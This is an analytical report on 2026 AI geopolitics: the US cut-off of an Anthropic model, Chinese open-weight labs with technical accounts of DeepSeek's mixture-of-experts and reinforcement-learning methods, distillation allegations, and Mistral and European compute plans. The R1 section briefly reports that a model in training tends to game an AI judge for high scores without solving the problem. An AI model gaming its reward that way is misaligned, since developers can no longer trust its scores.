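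India's IT ministry took the most concrete step when it began testing critical government software with other frontier models. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said India could not wait for access to Mythos. He described the substitutes as 60% to 70% as capable but didn't say how that was measured. The suspension was only part of the cause. India was not among the original Glasswing participants, so its government had been trying to join the programme and had not lost a model it already used.

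Price was a second reason for companies to look elsewhere. The Information reports that developers felt let down by Fable 5's withdrawal, and that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was trying Chinese open-weight models to limit its AI spending. By August, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens, or units of text, that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026). It cost roughly twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some customers may have stayed away because they feared another withdrawal, but many seem to have decided that a cheaper model was good enough.

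### How reliable access is

The suspension showed that the American government can cut off access to a commercial AI model worldwide within hours, without consulting allies. A single case gives almost no indication of how often this will happen. The government reversed its decision in less than three weeks and did not restrict older models.

Other decisions from the same weeks are better evidence of a pattern. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the result as essentially a licensing regime for frontier models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignored the voluntary process. Some of the strongest American models, especially those that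 are good at hacking, will therefore probably reach foreign users late or with conditions. A complete cut-off of ordinary AI services is less likely. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises on digital policy, similarly said that the "kill switch" had become real but thought large or lasting cut-offs of office software and cloud hosting unlikely.

The June order also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, a future U.S. government could exclude only foreigners and would face less opposition at home.

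### Whether an open-weight or national model would have helped

An open-weight model protects its users against this kind of order if they run it on their own machines. Renting the same model from an American cloud company gives much less protection.

In June 2026, the protection offered by open-weight models would have made little difference to most people. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could switch the same evening to Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model, which were probably at least as good as any open-weight model at the time. Users lost what Fable 5 could do beyond the next best system, and no downloadable model could replace that. Open weights would matter far more if the US government restricted all American models at once, which it has never done.

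A national model has the same limitation. Even in October, Mistral's best model was weaker than one of Anthropic's lesser ones. A French company that had moved to Mistral as a precaution would have used weaker AI all year to avoid losing Fable 5 for 19 days. That may be a sensible trade-off for defence or critical infrastructure, since a government might need the model most during a dispute with Washington. It is harder to justify for ordinary office work. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should consider smaller, more efficient models, and said that the fear of being left behind benefits the companies selling the technology.

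The cheapest protection is a tested fallback, such as an open-weight model that an organisation keeps ready while it uses the best American one. Testing in advance matters because switching is slow. Gupta reports that a company changing models may need new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. For the same reason, companies that left Anthropic in June may be slow to return.

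## China: open-weight models built under chip controls

Chinese laboratories make the strongest AI models outside the United States, although China has about a seventh of the American compute by the October 2026 count. They manage this partly through engineering that saves computation and partly, according to American companies, through copying. They also let anyone download most of their best models. The Chinese government supports the work with national plans that are mostly about using AI throughout the economy and give very little space to general AI. Analysts disagree about whether China is in the race that Washington describes.

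### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

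The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in several areas, including core algorithms and high-end chips. Five years later, the United States restricted exports of those chips to China. The State Council also wanted companies and universities to share open-source work, so the government supported openness long before China's open models became famous.

AI Plus, a policy of spreading AI through the whole economy, followed in 2024. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the policy aims to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The target means little without a definition of integration, since a factory that designs its products with AI and an office that occasionally uses a chatbot could both count.

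In March 2026 the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, made AI Plus a national priority. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the 2021 plan. AI Plus now covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. In Euclera's English translation, China intends to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". In a passage on algorithms, the planners call for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

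Chip controls also shaped the plan. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points to a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centres, and to tighter control over local governments that had rushed to build data centres regardless of demand. China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, so many scarce chips sit in small private installations that use them less efficiently. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can reduce this waste.

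### Mixture of experts in DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how it works. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, the usual large block of parameters gives way to 257 smaller blocks, the experts. One processes every token. For the other 256, the model computes a score for how well each expert suits the token, picks the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs. Each chosen expert's weight in the sum is

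weight of expert *i* = score of expert *i* ÷ sum of the eight chosen scores.

An expert whose score is twice another's therefore has twice the influence on the result.

The design can fail if the model keeps choosing the same few experts. The chips holding those experts become overloaded while others sit idle, and the unused experts learn nothing. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the model chooses among them. After every training step, the correction falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises slightly for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights in the formula still come from the original scores.

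A common rule of thumb shows how much computation this saves:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens.

Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many. This slightly overstates V3's saving, because a dense model could probably match it with fewer parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model did better on most benchmarks than Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which uses 11 times as many parameters per token. V3's design saves computation but not memory, since anyone who runs the model must still keep all 671 billion parameters loaded.

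DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slow connections to other chips. Slow connections delay a mixture-of-experts model like V3 more than most designs, because tokens constantly move between chips to reach their experts. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that most of these transfers happened while the chips were calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the more usual 16-bit ones.

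### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The main training run used about 96% of those hours, running on 2,048 H800s for about 54 days.

The figure covers only the official training of V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and uses an assumed rent instead of the purchase price of the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The figure is therefore the cost of repeating the run for someone who already knew exactly what to do. It isn't comparable to an American laboratory's annual budget because it leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent to develop the model.

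The claim about the run itself is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than the reported figure because it assumes cheaper computation. V3 therefore fits the usual relationship between computation and results. DeepSeek worked very efficiently, and an American laboratory could use the same methods with many more chips.

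### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek didn't use a second AI model to judge these answers, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

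For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compared them with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely. Limits on each update stop the model from changing too abruptly. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a base model that succeeds some of the time.

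R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and gave its most common answer. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to go back and correct itself without being taught to.

But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on good answers, including ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores.

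R1 mattered for the competition because a laboratory with a good base model no longer needed a huge collection of human reasoning to start training a reasoning model. It could instead reward the model for correct answers, which are easy to check, and DeepSeek had published the method.

### The models of 2026 and their chips

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as V3, so DeepSeek's progress has not come from efficiency alone.

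V4-Pro's larger advance is that it needs less computation and memory to process long documents. A language model keeps a record of the text it has already processed and uses it for each new token, so the work grows with the length of the text. V4-Pro compresses that record. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for the record. This lets a company with few chips serve many more users.

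DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. This fits the outside estimates of four to seven months, though DeepSeek's figure relies on standard benchmarks, where Chinese models tend to look strongest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and treats the change as evidence that withholding chips doesn't preserve a lead. The change doesn't establish this, because the gap narrowed while Chinese companies were using legally bought H800s, smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, and it might have narrowed further without the controls.

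Other Chinese laboratories are at a similar level or ahead. In September 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, against 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). These scores predate version 5 of the index, so they can't be compared with the score of 46 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

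It is harder to establish which chips these companies use. One technique for V4 overlaps calculation with data transfer. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and it sped up ordinary use of the model by 50% to 73%. This is good evidence that DeepSeek wants V4 to run well on Huawei hardware, but not that it trained the model on Huawei chips. The code DeepSeek released for the technique is for Nvidia chips. Zhipu has adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

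Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina collection that compatibility with Chinese chips has in practice become a condition for large public contracts. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half as much for electricity. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design. Companies therefore have reason to advertise their work with Chinese chips, while a company that trained on smuggled ones would have strong reason not to disclose it. Public statements probably exaggerate how far the laboratories have moved away from Nvidia.

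### Distillation and the American accusation

Laboratories commonly use distillation on their own models. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 to specialise in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. This student model can match the probabilities its teachers assign to every possible next token, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. DeepSeek also used R1 to teach smaller models to reason.

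An outside developer usually has to settle for a cruder version of distillation. It sends a closed model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. This saves it much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

American officials and companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale without permission. In a report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic alleged nearly 200 million unauthorised exchanges with its models and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS* (Khalid, 2026). Anthropic also named Moonshot and DeepSeek.

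If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 200 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the text DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on, so distillation on this scale couldn't replace the main training run. But it could easily supply most of the data for the later stages, because DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, less than a hundredth of the alleged number of exchanges.

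The evidence for the accusation comes from Anthropic's own records, which Khalid notes nobody has audited. Such records can show that a group of accounts sent an enormous number of similar questions. They are weaker evidence of who controlled the accounts, and even weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories, and its chief executive has called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China. But only the company that runs a model can see this kind of traffic, so no neutral party could have observed it. The allegation seems plausible, but the exact numbers and the share assigned to each company are more doubtful.

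China's Commerce Ministry had rejected a similar charge from American agencies before Anthropic's report came out. Business Standard reported in October that Beijing also accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly while denying China the best chips. That accusation may be fair, but it doesn't rebut the charge against China.

American companies disagree about distillation and open weights. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed an open letter that defended distillation as a standard technique and warned against early restrictions on open weights. By mid-September, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Microsoft rents out computing time, so both also have commercial reasons for their view.

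It is still unknown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. R1-Zero improved at mathematics by checking its own answers, without a teacher model, and V4's more efficient handling of long text came from engineering that nobody could copy from Claude's answers. Distillation probably contributes more to the breadth and polish of Chinese models than to their basic ability. Relying on it also makes a laboratory dependent on the companies it is trying to overtake, because only existing models can be distilled.

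### Why companies give their weights away

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu spend heavily on models and then let competitors download them, partly because they are short of chips. A laboratory that lacks the chips to serve millions of foreign users loses fewer sales by giving its model away. Foreign cloud companies can run the model on their own hardware, including Nvidia chips that the developer couldn't legally buy. Sun describes DeepSeek's release of R1 under a very permissive licence as a rational bet for a company short of compute, and one that happens to serve the state's goals.

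Chinese models are widely used abroad. Khalid writes that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in August 2026, more than Meta's or Google's. American customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, have used Chinese models for more than 30% of their tokens each week since February, with a peak of 46%. Both numbers somewhat overstate China's position, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly and OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, whereas large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

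The main attraction of these models is their low price. When any cloud company can offer the same model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, and an efficient design keeps that cost low. Governments also value models they can retrain in their own languages. Singapore built its SEA-LION models on open models that include Qwen, and Indonesia adapted SEA-LION for its public services. In Saudi Arabia, the company Humain runs a platform on a Chinese open model while buying advanced chips from Nvidia, according to Business Standard.

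Open-weight models give China influence abroad, though less control than an American company has over a closed model. Programmers abroad learn Chinese tools and build products on them, which makes the next Chinese model the easiest one to adopt. Beijing can't switch off a model that someone in Jakarta has already downloaded, though it could stop the release of the next version.

Giving away weights makes it harder for Chinese AI companies to catch up in revenue with OpenAI and Anthropic, which already earn far more. Some may therefore become less open. Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights were available, so for some time it was the model's only seller. Chorzempa points out that nothing in the five-year plan stops a laboratory such as Alibaba from closing its models.

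### Whether Beijing wants superintelligence

The idea of a race to general AI took hold in Washington after ChatGPT's release. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to a belief among Biden administration officials that general AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. If that belief is right, China must either be racing already or be about to start.

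Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, rejects this picture in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. He criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He argues that the United States and China are on different paths to leadership in AI and that neither can achieve real dominance. In an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divided the rivalry into at least five races, so a country could reach the best model first and still lose most of the others. Besides invention, these races include putting AI to work in the economy, in national security and in the technology that other countries adopt.

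*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further and argues that the race isn't worth running. The Asia Society piece argues against the idea of a permanent advantage by pointing out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

China's official documents mostly support Kahl's view. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing prioritizes broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, didn't mention general AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, infers in the DigiChina collection that officials see general AI as a worthwhile but distant goal. She adds that the Chinese term in the five-year plan literally means "general-purpose AI", which describes what a system can be used for and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

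There is evidence on the other side. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The point about translation is also weaker than it seems, because Xinhua, the state news agency, used the words "artificial general intelligence" in English in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The plan's section on brain science includes another goal that gets less attention, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The planners also want feasibility studies for extremely large computing clusters, which a country would need for frontier training but could also use for ordinary services.

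The laboratories are much more direct than the government about wanting to build AGI. DeepSeek names it as its aim in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create it. At a company conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Executives say such things partly to attract investors and researchers, but the American race also began with companies that had these ambitions, well before the US government took an interest.

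Beijing's handling of chips may be better evidence of its views than what it says. It held back most H200s to protect its own chip industry, which suggests it is preparing for a long competition. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away, and that the first country to build it would dominate the world, would probably take every H200 it could get and give them to its two or three best laboratories. Signs of a change would include Beijing concentrating the country's compute in a few laboratories or telling them to stop publishing their best weights.

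American policymakers may be giving too much weight to China's intent, however. Kahl may be right that China isn't sprinting, but if Chinese laboratories stay about four months behind American ones, they will still reach dangerous abilities about four months later, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended it.

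## France: Mistral and the state's plan for computing power

Mistral makes the best model outside the United States and China, but with very few chips. French policy since 2025 has therefore focused mostly on computing power and who will pay for it. President Emmanuel Macron has announced investments comparable in size to the largest American projects, but a much smaller amount has a named investor and a date.

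### The Villani report, Mistral and the AI Act

France has had an AI strategy since March 2018, when Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a report on the subject. He recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence, and Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. The plan, made more than four years before ChatGPT was released, did not include a national language model.

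Arthur Mensch, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in spring 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. That June the company raised €105 million in its first funding round, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised it.

Mistral soon also had political influence. In late 2023 the EU institutions were finishing negotiations on the AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

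France got part of what it wanted. The final law has binding rules for general-purpose models, but the strictest apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that release their models under a free licence are exempt from some of the other duties.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

Britain started a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 to deal with the dangers of frontier models, and a smaller meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the next full summit in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit, and widened the agenda to include innovation and economic growth.

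*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is a first-hand account by the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He writes that the organisers had removed the discussion of risk altogether. Participants who wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to hire rooms in hotels around Paris. The new International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, was given a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped the summit series would continue as it began, and his disappointment affects the account. But he also found little discussion of the harms AI already causes, so the organisers had not simply shifted attention from distant dangers to present ones.

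The final statement contained no firm commitments. China and India signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American government had reportedly insisted beforehand that the statement leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations, and observers attributed its refusal partly to the remaining language on diversity and inclusion. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

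Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, which he compared to Stargate, the $500 billion American project. The two are comparable only per person, since the United States has about five times as many people. The two largest pledges, which made up 46% to 64% of the French total, came from abroad. The United Arab Emirates offered €30 billion to €50 billion for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investor Brookfield offered €20 billion.

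E15's *Macron si staví politický pomník z umělé inteligence* reports that Macron obtained a further €93 billion of foreign investment pledges in 2026. About half of that is for three data centres that Japan's SoftBank plans to build in northern France by 2031. Brookfield raised its planned investment to €30 billion. France attracts these investors partly because its 57 nuclear reactors supply steady power and it has electricity to export.

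Data centres in France bring construction work and tax revenue, but their owners decide who rents the chips. These data centres contribute to sovereign AI only if French developers can use the chips on terms that a foreign owner can't easily change.

At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for European AI. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) reports that the Commission assembled €50 billion of this from programmes that the EU had already approved. The other €150 billion was a five-year pledge by private investors, including the American firms Blackstone and KKR, who attached conditions about regulation. Warso asks how much of that private capital was coming to Europe anyway.

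### Mistral Large 4

Mistral presented Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral's model card lists 52 billion active parameters. Like DeepSeek's models, Large 4 is a mixture of experts. Each token goes to four of 128 experts, plus one that processes every token. The model accepts text and images and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

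Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. It had trained the previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many calculations per second as an H200, so the new cluster was about three times as powerful. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, the cluster drew around 8 megawatts, less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States.

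Mistral has not said whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act, but a rough calculation shows that it could. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, the model would reach the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which also uses 49 billion parameters per token, on 33 trillion tokens. The hardware is consistent with training on that scale, since 3,800 Blackwell chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed for 16-bit numbers perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The EU's AI Act, which France tried to soften in 2023, may therefore apply in full to France's best model.

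The published test results come mostly from Mistral itself. Gerke, in *Large 4*, notes that the company compared its model with other open-weight models and avoided direct comparison with American ones, which are well ahead in coding. Large 4 does better in cybersecurity, where it solved 18 of 19 hacking exercises within 40 minutes, against 16 for an earlier version of Zhipu's GLM. Its success rate on a test of automated office work was 59.9%, up from 6.3% for the previous model, though Gerke cautions that independent tests have yet to confirm this jump. On the independent Artificial Analysis index, Large 4 scores less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so it can be called close to the frontier only on particular tasks.

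Mistral has also become less open. It released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. Companies can still download Large 4, retrain it and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. The change protects Mistral's income, because large cloud companies can't use Mistral's own model to undercut it.

### What Mistral's money can buy

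Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion on 8 September 2026, after talks that the press had reported during the summer. The company told Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, that this was the largest equity round ever raised by a privately owned European technology firm. Its valuation a year earlier was €11.7 billion, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding*.

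Mistral, France's national champion in AI, has mostly foreign backers. South Korea's Samsung led its €3 billion Series D round, together with the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists as investors funds managed by BlackRock, the American venture firm a16z, the state of Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral since 2025 and owns about 11% of it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

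Mensch said the new money would go into data centres, partly to rent computing power to other companies. According to Journal du Net's *A son premier sommet, Mistral se mue en full-stack AI company*, the company set targets in May of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. In October Mensch said that Mistral would increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and raise more capital. If the sixfold increase refers to power and would bring Mistral to roughly 200 megawatts, the company had a little over 30 megawatts in October.

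The 200 megawatts will cost far more than Mistral raised. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At that price, €3 billion buys around 60 megawatts, and 200 megawatts cost €9 billion to €10 billion. In May Mistral put its total infrastructure investment at €4 billion. It expects revenue of at least €1 billion by the end of 2026, but that won't cover the difference. It will need loans, more shareholders or rented capacity.

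Some of the rented capacity will come from Campus AI, a joint venture of Mistral, Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX at Fouju, south-east of Paris. The venture plans 1.4 gigawatts there and up to 3 gigawatts across France, according to ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*. Mistral is the first customer but has secured only 96 megawatts, with an option to grow to 200. The partners expect the 96 megawatts to be ready in early 2028. Bpifrance says the expansion should give Mistral priority access to large amounts of computing power.

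### Macron's plan for a gigawatt

In a video on 15 November 2026, Macron proposed to speed this up with European money. He wants one gigawatt of capacity before the end of 2028, two years before Mistral aims to reach that amount, and about €50 billion over five years to pay for it. He said the capacity would let Mistral "stay in the competition, or even go further", according to Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*. He also wants European data centres to reserve some of their computing power for European companies, which would address the problem of foreign ownership. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that he also called for the certification of AI models meant for children.

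€50 billion is about $57 billion, which is within Huang's range for one gigawatt, so the budget is realistic.

The gigawatt looks less impressive next to American sites. Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Europe's gigawatt would be only 6% larger, would arrive 27 months later and would probably consist of several sites, while Colossus 2 belongs to one company. How far behind Europe would be in late 2028 depends on how fast the largest American site grows in the meantime:

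- If the largest site doubles every year, it reaches 946 × 2^(27/12), or about 4,500 megawatts, and Europe has 22% of that.
- If it doubles every two years, it reaches about 2,060 megawatts, and Europe has just under half.

These growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so Europe's gigawatt would provide more computing power than Colossus 2 did in 2026. But American companies will be buying the same chips.

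One gigawatt would still transform Mistral, which trained its best model on less than a hundredth of that. It would also be a large step for France. In a post reproduced in Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026), Macron wrote that all French data centres together had 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, slightly less than Colossus 2 alone. He added that France has reserved 25 gigawatts of electricity for data-centre projects, so power supply is not the main obstacle.

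The plan's obstacles are money and time. Mistral's own 200 megawatts and its 96 megawatts at Campus AI make up less than a third of the planned gigawatt. Macron wants to defend the plan in EU budget negotiations, where other countries may ask why they should pay for a French company's chips. He leaves office in May 2027, and his successor will decide what France contributes.

### The commitments of December 2026

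The proposal came two days after EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI, at a meeting in Dublin where Mensch also spoke. Von der Leyen said that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty" and that the Commission would propose how to finance it. The Brussels Times reports that the leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

Von der Leyen also described the Commission's plan for seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large shared data centres. The Commission is mobilising around €30 billion for them, of which up to €10 billion is public money. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU can give up to €500 million to each of four smaller projects and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones. The participating countries match the EU's contribution, which could total €5 billion. Applications closed on 12 November.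 The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and construction should start later that year, so few of the gigafactories are likely to be running before Macron's deadline.

On 2 December, at the Élysée Palace, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted European leaders and the heads of Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The eight companies signed a declaration with the leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia.

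ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026) lists Europe's five priorities. The first is a European "hyperscaler", a cloud company large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones, which would also support frontier models. The others are a chip design centre, AI agents for industry, a sensing network for defence and infrastructure, and AI for aircraft design. ASML and Mistral are to build the computing capacity.

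The declaration contains no financing and doesn't assign companies to projects, according to Dagens PS's *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris*. Macron said that budgets and timelines were still open, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035, but hasn't explained how it arrived at the figure.

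Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) to buy stakes in AI, chip and space companies. Macron supports a €50 billion fund. His November plan had the same figure, and it is unclear whether he means the same money.

Seven countries and the Commission also launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as combining public computing power with private investment. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years, though part of this will be computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The seven governments are studying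 whether to add 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. That is three times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, though the public machines may be older. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and will study new methods and models of the physical world before it tries to build a better chatbot.

| Item | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
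|---|---|---|
| Mistral's September funding round | €3 billion | complete |
| EFAI, private partners | €800 million over five years, partly in kind | pledged |
| EFAI, public computing time | 100 million chip-hours a year | under study |
| Projects from 80 companies | over €3 billion | presented in Paris |
| Gigafactories | about €30 billion, up to €10 billion of it public | no winners yet |
| Macron's gigawatt | about €50 billion over five years | proposal |
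| STEF | €50 billion | in preparation |
| Five priorities of the Paris declaration | none given | signed, without a budget |

Private investors led the only completed item. The French plan announced in November needs more than 16 times as much. On 3 December, the day after the summit, Macron again called for more public and private investment, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

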